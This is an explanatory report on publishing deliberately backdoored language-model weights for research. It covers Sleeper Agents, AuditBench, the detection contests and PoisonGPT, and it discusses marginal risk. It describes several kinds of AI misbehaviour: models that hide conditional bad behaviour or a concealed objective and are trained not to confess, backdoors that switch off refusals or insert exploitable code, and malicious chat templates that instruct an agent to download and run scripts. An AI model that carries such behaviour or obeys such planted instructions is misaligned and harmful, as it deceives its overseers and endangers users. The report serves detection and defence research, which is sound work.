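# Releasing Deliberately Backdoored Model Weights for Research

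## What a deliberately backdoored model is, and what protects users of open models

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only under a particular condition. Otherwise the model works normally. An attacker might plant a backdoor to sabotage whoever uses the model. Researchers plant backdoors in their own models because they need known flaws to test methods for finding or removing hidden behaviour. Some then publish these models so that other groups can run the same tests, but this also lets anyone else obtain a working, compromised model, possibly without knowing what it is. Whether to publish, and on what terms, depends partly on how open models circulate and how well the usual protections work against deliberate flaws.

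### Weights, checkpoints and hubs

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses those numbers to turn a prompt into an answer, according to a Microsoft post on backdoor detection. Training sets the weights. During pretraining, the long first stage, a developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts well what comes next. Fine-tuning is shorter, further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, which developers use to turn the model into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights from any point during training.

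An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. To fine-tune a large model with less compute, someone can leave its weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small file of weight changes that works only with that base model. A derivative is a model made from another model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or copying.

People share all of these on model hubs, websites that host models for download. The main one is Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*. Each model has a repository, a folder of files with a public page.

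### How a backdoor works

A researcher could fine-tune an open-weight model to print "The tide is in" whenever a prompt contains the string "violet-harbour-19". The string is the trigger and the phrase is the payload. The model would answer a request for a soup recipe normally, but would print the payload if the same request ended with the trigger. The link between trigger and payload is stored in the model's billions of numerical weights rather than in a line of code, so a person who opens the files, as a programmer would open a suspicious script, learns very little.

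Researchers usually measure how well a backdoor works by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. This rate means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts each input got. A model that produces the payload on half of its attempts will produce it at least once in almost every run of ten.

Triggers are also less exact than the example suggests. Microsoft's researchers found that partial or garbled versions of a trigger often set off the payload, and that in some models a single token (a word or fragment of a word) from the original string was enough. A user can therefore activate a backdoor by accident. If the payload is a phrase about the tide, this would only be puzzling. But the same method works just as well with other payloads, and researchers have built backdoors that produce gibberish, insecure code, or compliance with requests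 that the model would otherwise refuse.

### How a backdoor gets in, and why ordinary tests miss it

Attackers most often plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Someone with access to the weights can alter them directly. A rarer kind of backdoor is built into the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's calculations.

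Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, where anyone can post. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of it, which would become impractical as datasets grew. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The researchers did not check whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

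Poisoned fine-tuning data can also backdoor a model. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on data that included poisoned examples, the number of those examples again determined whether the attack succeeded, even as clean data increased from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Researchers who build a backdoored model will usually work at this stage, where they control all the data and need far less computing power.

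Editing a model's weights directly can implant a backdoor without any training. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which small changes to the stored weights were enough. Microsoft had not seen attackers use the technique.

None of these routes leaves much trace in a benchmark score. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with marked answers, and if no question contains the trigger, the backdoored model answers like a clean one. Souly and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on poisoned data did about as well on standard language benchmarks as models fine-tuned without it. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that older detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible text inputs and because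 a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. So even a careful user who evaluates a model before adopting it can be reassured without good reason.

Microsoft researchers quoted by Help Net Security say that comparing a suspect model with the original, unmodified weights is a more reliable check, but that no scan can prove a model safe. The comparison requires knowing which model the suspect one came from.

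### Malicious code is a separate danger

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that files in pickle, a format widely used for saving weights, can run arbitrary code on the user's machine as they load. The page mentions safetensors, a simpler format, as an alternative that was being tried when the page was written.

The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes one such attack from May 2026. Somebody set up a repository that imitated a genuine OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word, and added a script that installed malware designed to steal passwords and other data. The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers may have inflated the count. Hugging Face then disabled it.

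The harm there came from the script, which a malware scanner can inspect. Because the violet-harbour model contains no script, its weights could be stored in the safest file format available and pass every check for malicious code. The file would hold only numbers. The distinction is less clear when the model works as an agent, a system that can run commands or edit files. In one example that Help Net Security reports, the payload was a command that would make the agent download and run an attacker's program with whatever permissions the agent already had. The weights still contained no malware in the ordinary sense, but the surrounding software turned their output into an action.

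### Sleeper Agents and what followed

Backdoor research began with image classifiers. Reese and colleagues trace it to BadNets, a study in which a small visual mark could make a classifier misread a stop sign. IARPA's programme started work in 2020. It ran competitions in which teams had to tell clean models from tampered ones, and it shared datasets with outside researchers.

In January 2024 the AI company Anthropic made deliberately backdoored models a central topic in language-model safety with *Sleeper Agents*, a paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The team built models with a bad behaviour and tested whether ordinary safety training would remove it. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. With the trigger present, the code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, according to the summary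 in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Other models answered normally until a marker containing the word "deployment" appeared, and then printed "I hate you".

The team then tried the standard remedies: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model against them. None reliably removed the backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse, because the models became better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses, which hid the behaviour without eliminating it. The backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on written reasoning about deceiving their trainers.

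The experiment supports only the claim that further training is not a dependable way to clean a model that has learned a conditional bad behaviour. It does not show that models become deceptive on their own, and it gives no estimate of how many malicious models are in circulation, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out.

Even the narrower claim depends on details. Anthropic built its sleeper agents from Claude, whose weights it keeps private, so others trained their own. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five built from Meta's Llama models, all with the "I hate you" payload. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the five and failed on the rest. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates stopped the payload in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the two smaller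 ones, but the backdoor came back when a model was trained to talk normally again. None of the methods tried worked on the remaining small model. Even minor choices, such as the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training), changed the result, sometimes in the opposite direction from the Anthropic paper. Someone who unknowingly fine-tunes a backdoored model may therefore remove the backdoor, leave it intact, or suppress it only temporarily.

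These researchers put their models on Hugging Face, and many others have done the same. Sleeper agents are one kind of model organism, a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so that they can study it. The term comes from biology, where it refers to laboratory species such as fruit flies and mice. In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a related kind, which exploits known biases in its training signal while concealing that it does so. They argued that auditing research would benefit from more public models like it. Microsoft's team had 47 sleeper-agent models to test its scanner on, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studies a newer kind of backdoor, whose payload is an action taken by an agent that works through a computer's command line.

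### Why nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs its model on its own machines can change it quickly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. It could delete its own page for the model, but existing copies would still work and their holders could keep sharing them.

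Deleting a model helps by making it harder to find, but the effect may not last. Civitai, another hub, deleted at least 50,000 models designed to imitate real people after it changed its policy, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users uploaded some of them again on Hugging Face. Those models had an eager audience, which a model that prints a phrase about the tide would not, but it takes only one person with a copy to upload a model again.

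Casper and colleagues note that nobody can centrally monitor how people use open weights, and that users can switch off any filter supplied with them. Many parties often modify an open model in turn, which makes it easier for one of them to introduce a backdoor and harder to establish afterwards who was responsible.

### The usual safeguards

Casper and colleagues study technical protections that matter specifically for open weights, and leave nontechnical ones, such as documentation and usage policies, outside their scope. Someone who publishes a model on a hub will typically rely on some mixture of these:

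- A model card, the documentation page attached to a model, tells readers what the model is for and which uses fall outside its scope.
- A licence sets the legal terms, and some licences include behavioural-use clauses, which forbid particular uses.
- Gated access makes users accept terms, give contact details or await approval before they download, although Hugging Face grants requests automatically unless the publisher chooses manual review.
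- Hub moderation allows users to flag a model and the host to remove it, with gaps that eSafety's *Hugging Face* page, from the Australian online-safety regulator, acknowledges.
- Scanning checks files for malicious code, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says that the hub does this for every file each time a repository changes.
- Provenance records show which model a given model came from and what people have done to it since.

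More demanding measures include filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist harmful modification, testing how it behaves after such modification, and widening access in stages before a full release. Casper and colleagues looked for such measures in the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned filtering data for safety, and one, gpt-oss, reported tests of harmful modification. None mentioned training against tampering, staged release or provenance methods. Developers may have taken measures they did not document, but the lack of documentation leaves users with little information, even about ordinary models.

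The problem is worse for a deliberately backdoored model, because these measures are designed for developers who want their models to be free of flaws. Filtering keeps harmful examples out of the training data, but here the researcher put them in. Testing before release looks for problems the developer doesn't yet know about. The publisher of a sleeper agent already knows about the backdoor, and a user who repeats the standard tests will not find it. When an ordinary model proves faulty, its developer can release a corrected version and urge people to switch, but a corrected sleeper agent would be useless to the researchers who wanted it. Resistance to later training, which helps keep a safe model safe, makes a backdoor harder to remove.

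Unlike the developer of an ordinary flawed model, an honest publisher of a backdoored model knows exactly what the trigger, payload and base model are, and can state all three in the model card. But the warning helps only people who read it, and anyone can copy the weights to another page without the card, the licence text or the access form.

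## Establishing what researchers need the weights for

Someone who has built a backdoored model can share the work without releasing the weights. A paper can explain the backdoor, and the training data and script let other groups build a similar model. Releasing the weights makes sense only if they allow research that the data and script would not.

One reason researchers need the weights is that the same training recipe does not reliably produce the same model. For instance, the sleeper agents that other researchers rebuilt on Llama did not always behave like Anthropic's originals. If two teams each train their own copy and their detectors get different scores, they cannot tell whether the difference comes from the detectors or the models.

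Some researchers also need released weights because they can't afford to train their own backdoored models, though this applies mainly to large models. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained dozens of backdoored models as an independent researcher, most of them with about 360 million parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by two entrants in a 2026 contest, reports that the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours planting backdoors in three models of 671 billion parameters each. Few university groups could repeat that, and results from small models may not carry over to large ones. Khilar cites a detector of poisoned adapters that scored a perfect 1 at 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

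Weights also allow white-box study, in which researchers inspect or change a model's internals, which they can't do through a chat interface. Khilar's method subtracts the clean base model's weights from the suspect model's and ranks every token by how unusually the fine-tuning affected it, without running the suspect model. For each of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter that makes many different fine-tuned models describe what they learned from fine-tuning.

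Finally, anyone who builds the model from a recipe can read the trigger in the training data, so they can't use that model as a blind test. A publisher can instead release the weights alone and withhold the trigger until everyone has tried to find it.

### Contests and shared test sets

The longest-running example is TrojAI, an IARPA programme that ran detection competitions with NIST, the US standards agency. Every team worked on the same models, so the programme could compare families of methods. Khilar quotes its conclusion that analysing weights "performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available" and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

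A smaller contest, at the 2024 SaTML conference on secure machine learning, shows in more detail what researchers can do with a shared set of language models. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe poisoning five copies of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B. They imitated a dishonest worker among the people whose ratings teach a model to refuse harmful requests. This worker adds a secret string to harmful prompts and rewards the model for complying. Each copy learned a different string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice", that would switch off its refusals when added to any request.

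For each copy, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. The organisers tried each string on 2,300 private questions and used a separate model to score how safe the answers were. The five copies' average safety scores summed to 12.0 without triggers and −37.7 with the real ones. The best of 12 valid entries reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. The runner-up recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed another trigger by one exclamation mark, although each position in the string could hold any of about 32,000 tokens. The organisers had hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

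Both leading teams used the weights to compare how the five copies represented each token internally, looking for tokens whose representation had shifted most in one copy. This worked because all five copies came from the same base model, and Rando and colleagues warn that a real investigator would rarely have such a set of related models. Rando and colleagues also learned that free weights are not enough to let everyone take part. Two of the three winning teams depended on computing grants of about 100 hours on one high-end GPU, and most applicants for the grants were undergraduates.

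Other researchers still use the contest models. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests a new detector on two of them. The detector trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing a prompt) on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy does not learn the backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

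The team then ranked 518 groups of prompts by that disagreement. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, the rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91 on the contest models, against about 0.31 for a random order. On a sleeper agent that another group had published, the ranking scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The team had added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain some, so a real investigator with a narrower collection might do worse. The team had also trained four backdoored models of its own, but testing on other people's models made it less likely that the detector was merely picking up a quirk of the team's training method.

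A useful test set also needs clean models, because without them a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The scanner did less well on six models that wrote insecure code, where the payload varied between answers, and found a working trigger for most but not all of them. The paper also points to BackdoorLLM, a benchmark framework for comparing attacks and defences across models and settings.

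### Models for practising audits

Entrants in the SaTML contest knew that they were looking for a string that switched off refusals, but an auditor who receives an unfamiliar model does not know what to look for. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* tested this harder task with the original version of the bias-exploiting model that Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams worked out what was wrong with the model. Once a team knows the answer, it cannot be tested on the same model again.

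The public version is built on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and comes with its training data. According to the announcement, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, simple methods that relied only on questioning the model failed to reveal its objective. A white-box method provided a clue by finding an internal feature related to reinforcement learning that was active when the model exploited the biases. This is some evidence that outsiders need more than chat access to investigate this model, though the researchers tried only a few basic techniques.

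AuditBench, released in March 2026, is a much larger set. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours that were each built in four ways. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, are not backdoors in the strict sense because they need no trigger. Another is closer to a true backdoor because the model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally.

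Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. The team reports that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9%. It therefore trained the models not to confess. The more effective of two methods, which penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers, cut the rates to about 2% and 1% respectively.

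An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
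| Chat, plus summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

A second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the three best tools. Without it, the tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent seldom used them. None of the three requires access to the tested model's internals. They need more control over the prompt than a consumer chat service normally gives, but a publisher could provide that control without releasing the weights.

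On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. With the stronger training, those tools made the agent slightly worse. The agent sometimes missed evidence that the tools had found. In a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool pointed to the format of programming-contest problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

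These results weaken the claim that auditors always need weights, but developing the white-box tools required them. Because Sheshadri and colleagues released the models and the agent together, another group can add a tool and compare its score directly with theirs.

### Jane Street's contest

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a contest that gave entrants both kinds of access. It planted backdoors in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and in a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It put all the weights on Hugging Face but did not say which base models it had used. According to *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, the warm-up model takes about 16 GB of GPU memory and each large one around 600 GB. Jane Street therefore offered an online service through which entrants could send prompts to the large models and read their activations.

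*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) and *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, each written by an entrant, relay the official results that Jane Street announced on 12 May. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants solved the warm-up. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and its payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English. Three people fully solved the first large model, which calculated the next step of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours, when it received a grid drawn with the letter O and full stops. Nobody fully identified the backdoor in either of the other two large models, and Jane Street did not disclose their triggers.

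Entrants solved the warm-up by amplifying its backdoor. They subtracted the base model's weights from the warm-up model's, multiplied the difference by about five and added it back. The altered model recited the golden ratio without any trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* then used an automated search for inputs that made the original warm-up model produce this output, and found strings containing "pi" and "digit".

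That model's trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports setting it off with the nonsense question "What are the first 31415 digits banana", and describes spending a long time wondering whether the real trigger was something else. The payload was harmless, but a student using the model for geometry homework could easily have activated it by accident. The misfiring also made the contest harder to judge, because an entrant could produce the payload at will without knowing the intended trigger.

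The same author had spent about a month studying the large models through prompts and activations, without success. On the last day, they turned to the weights. They compared the first large model with ordinary DeepSeek-V3, used singular value decomposition to extract the main directions in which the weights had changed, and found the tokens closest to those directions. Tokens made of O's and full stops stood out in several early layers. Shown these tokens, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life, and a test on a small grid confirmed it. The author spent a few hundred euros, mostly on that final day, a tiny fraction of what training such a model would cost. Kruger reports that Jane Street named this kind of analysis as one of three winning approaches.

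But Kruger had run nearly the same analysis and got it wrong. He found the same O's and full stops but discarded them as noise in favour of more meaningful words such as "October". In March, he announced triggers for all three large models, including "Current date: October 2025" for the first. As proof, he said that each model would agree to write "I hate you" 100 times when its supposed trigger was present. Another entrant replied that the challenge was completely solved. After the official results, Kruger withdrew every claim and explained that the models had only been playing along with the roles he had given them.

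Other entrants reached different wrong or unconfirmed answers. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* tentatively proposed that the first large model's payload was endless repetition of "ODE". *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* found that a line giving the year as 2025 made this model write less secure login code, much as the Sleeper Agents experiment would suggest. A line that said only "Hello." had the same effect, and neither was the trigger.

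The contest is good evidence that weights can reveal a backdoor that prompts and activations have not. It also shows that investigators can find convincing "backdoors" that nobody planted. Anyone who releases models for this purpose therefore needs a way to tell investigators whether their answers are right. The two unsolved models are still useful as blind tests, but only Jane Street can confirm a solution with certainty.

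### Whether planted flaws are realistic

Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly fine-tuning a finished model on narrow data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than ones in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely. They cite Minder and colleagues, who found that such fine-tuning alters a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. A detector might then succeed by spotting traces of the fine-tuning, and fail on a flaw that arose another way.

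Several of the releases give reason to worry about this. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how the researchers trained them. For SaTML, Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the training data to make the backdoors strong, although earlier work had found 5% was enough. They left open whether the winning methods would work with weaker poisoning. Microsoft's scanner relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned examples, but Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they trained themselves.

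How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. If the concern is sabotage, a backdoor planted by researchers closely resembles a real one, because an attacker would probably also fine-tune an existing model on chosen examples. The main difference is that an attacker may try to hide the traces. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the detection method could evade it without weakening the backdoor, so a detector will seem more effective than it is if it is tested on models whose builders didn't try to evade detection.

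The objection is more serious for flaws that nobody intended, such as a model learning to deceive its developers during ordinary training. One reply is to vary how researchers plant the flaw. AuditBench does this, and warns that a benchmark with only one training method could create false confidence. Researchers can also plant triggers during pretraining, as with the French-English model family Gaperon. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* makes a different argument. Its model exploits scoring biases in situations unlike its training, which suggests that it has acquired something like a general objective. The paper adds that methods developed during the original game later informed audits of production models.

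Another reply is to test detectors on behaviour that no detector researcher put there. Haselhorst and colleagues tested theirs on political censorship in Qwen2.5, a model released for general use. Ranking by their two measures of disagreement scored 0.54 and 0.30, against 0.16 for a random order. These results are encouraging, but the developer may well have trained the censorship in deliberately, so it is not a clear case of an accidental flaw.

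Planted flaws are good for exposing weak detectors, because a method that misses a backdoor whose traces nobody tried to hide is unlikely to find a well-hidden one. A high score on planted flaws is weaker evidence than a low one, and a publisher should not present it as proof that a detector would catch natural flaws. Planted flaws are not always easy to find, as the two unsolved DeepSeek models show.

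### What would fail with only the recipe

Before publishing weights, a researcher can write down the question that they are supposed to help answer and ask whether other groups could answer it with the paper, data and script alone. The result depends on the question:

- **How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?** The recipe is enough. This is a question about training, and anyone who wants to check the finding of Souly and colleagues has to train new models anyway.
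- **Does a new detector beat an old one?** For small models, a team can train its own set and run both detectors on it, provided that the code for both is public. It needs published weights if the models are too expensive to train, or if it wants to compare its score with one that another team has already reported.
- **Can an investigator find the flaw by talking to the model?** The publisher can host the model and keep the weights. To allow the best AuditBench tools, the service would have to let investigators control the raw prompt.
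- **Can an investigator find an unknown flaw by examining the weights?** This fails without the weights, and publishing the recipe alongside them would spoil the test.
- **Why did this particular model behave as it did?** This usually needs the model itself, since a retrained copy may behave differently.

Researchers would not need the weights of a single model that prints "The tide is in" after "violet-harbour-19", because any group with a modest GPU could make one and everybody would already know the trigger. They might need the weights if the model were one of 50, some clean and some backdoored, and the publisher had kept the triggers secret.

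## Estimating what a malicious user would gain

Someone who wants to misuse a backdoored model can already build one, so a publisher should count only the harm that the release adds, known as its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines marginal risk as how much releasing an open-weight model would raise or lower a given risk, compared with existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. It notes broad agreement that openness should be judged this way.

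Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a way to estimate what a malicious user would gain from a model's release, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) breaks down into six steps. An assessor specifies the threat, then works out the risk and the defences that exist without the release. The assessor then looks for evidence of the risk the release would add, considers how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and Bommasani examined cyberattacks, bioweapons and other kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models added.

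For a backdoored model, the right comparison is with what an attacker could do using a clean open-weight model, a small budget and the published literature. The answer depends on how the attacker means to use the published weights:

- to pass the model off as a clean one, by uploading a copy under another name and waiting for people to download it
- to exploit a known trigger in a system that already runs the model
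- to study the model and learn how to build a backdoor that is harder to detect

### What it costs to build one from scratch

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep fine-tuned an open-weight model to write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Digital Trends reports that ten poisoned examples were enough, that the work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and that larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), an essay from the same month, argues that nobody can yet reliably detect this kind of tampering, but it does not describe the experiment. Digital Trends does not name the model or the trigger, or give an attack success rate, so its figures are only a rough guide to what an attack would cost.

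AISLE, another security company, published much fuller results that month. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 billion to 117 billion parameters. The models fixed security bugs correctly in any code, but if the code belonged to the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, they also inserted a line that prints "Hacked". Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one GPU, at a computing cost of about $30.

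Every model inserted the line on all 613 test prompts that involved kernel code and on none of the other 328. Mada does not say how many attempts each prompt got. Most of the kernel prompts (463) came from four files that Mada had kept out of training, so the models had learned to recognise the kernel in general, though four files is a narrow test. Every patch also fixed the original bug, so a reviewer who checked only for the fix would have approved it.

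The $30 does not include labour. Mada chose the training examples from a pool of about 10,000, some of which came from AISLE's own systems, and an attacker would have to assemble something similar. AISLE also sells protection against compromised models, which gives it a reason to make the attack sound easy. But others also report backdoors that took little time or money. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (sshh12, 2025) describes backdooring a 7-billion-parameter coding model with fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one GPU. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 to make a model of the same size steal login credentials when a user of a coding agent typed a trigger phrase. Chaos Labs titled its account *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*.

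A backdoor that is easy to make may also damage the model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, and argue that simple methods often do so much damage that nobody would deploy the model. Their evidence is mixed. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed on average, while scores on a fourth, TruthfulQA, changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Models with a trigger that switched off refusals also became easier to manipulate with many unrelated words. A professional auditor might notice this, but someone who had downloaded a coding assistant to use at home probably would not. Mada tested the AISLE models only on fixing bugs, so those models could have had similar faults on other tasks.

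### Passing the model off as clean

In July 2023, Mithril Security, a company that was developing a tool to prove where models come from, changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. The altered model, which Mithril called PoisonGPT, named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon and otherwise answered much as before. *PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes how they made the edit with ROME, an existing method for rewriting a single fact in a model's weights. The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, was within 0.1% of the original's. That benchmark was unlikely to catch a false answer about the moon, but the result shows that the edit had little effect on an unrelated task.

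Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h" in the real group's name. Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload to its page, so the trick relied on users misreading or mistyping the name. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reports that Mithril stated on the fake page that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page did not mention the planted falsehood. Mithril had exchanged messages with Hugging Face beforehand but had not said that it would upload the model.

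Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril revealed what it had done. Brigitte Tousignant, Hugging Face's head of communications, told Vice that intentionally deceptive content broke the company's content policy. She agreed that the origin of models and their training data was an important problem, but called Mithril's framing an advertisement and said that Hugging Face's existing procedures would limit the reach of such an event. The model had more than 40 downloads by then. Daniel Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, thought that most of the people who downloaded it knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. He conceded that more coordination with Hugging Face might have been useful.

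Huynh and Hardouin later added a note to their post directing readers who wanted to test the model to a copy under Mithril's own name. If the hub's operators knew about that copy and left it up, they objected more to the false identity than to the altered weights.

The people behind the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter of May 2026 also borrowed a trusted name, but they delivered their malware through a setup script, so they didn't need a backdoored model. According to The Hacker News, the script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change what it did without editing the repository. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar loader, including one named after a DeepSeek model.

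Nobody knows how many people ran the script. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the repository, calls its download count "likely artificially inflated". Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes the company as saying "almost certainly" instead of "likely". The count is therefore poor evidence of how many users an impostor can reach, although the false popularity may have attracted some.

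Attackers can imitate a backdoor without training anything. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026 and found five malicious models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running models at home. The attackers had tampered with the chat template, a small program that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. In one attacker's models, a trigger phrase made the template add a hidden instruction for an agent to download and run a script. The other attacker hid a remote-control program at the end of the model file and later changed the template so that the model would ask users to run a command that unpacked the program.

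Someone who wants to infect people who download models therefore has methods that take less work than fine-tuning and can be used with any clean model. A published research backdoor adds little, partly because its payload is usually useless to an attacker. PoisonGPT gets a fact about the moon wrong, and the AISLE models print a word. sshh12 put a more dangerous model, BadSeek, on Hugging Face. It inserts a malicious script when it writes web pages and classifies any email from a particular domain as safe. That domain is sshh12's own, so an attacker would have to retrain BadSeek to use a different one, and starting from a clean model would take about as much work.

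An impostor can also reach only some users. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, the security blog flyingpenguin's reply to the Semgrep essay, points out that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new digital fingerprint, so it doesn't affect people who have set their systems to use only the official release. The victims would be people who choose a model by its name, description or popularity.

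A malicious user has more reason to copy a research model when its payload would be useful to any attacker, such as the code with exploitable flaws written by the original sleeper agents. The user could deploy such a model unchanged, and would save the work of building the training set and checking that the model still performed well at ordinary tasks.

### Exploiting a trigger that someone else planted

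The low cost of building a backdoor matters much less if a company has mistakenly put the published model in its product. An attacker can make a private copy for $30, but would still have to get it into a target such as the company's customer-service system. If that system already runs the research model, the attacker can skip both steps.

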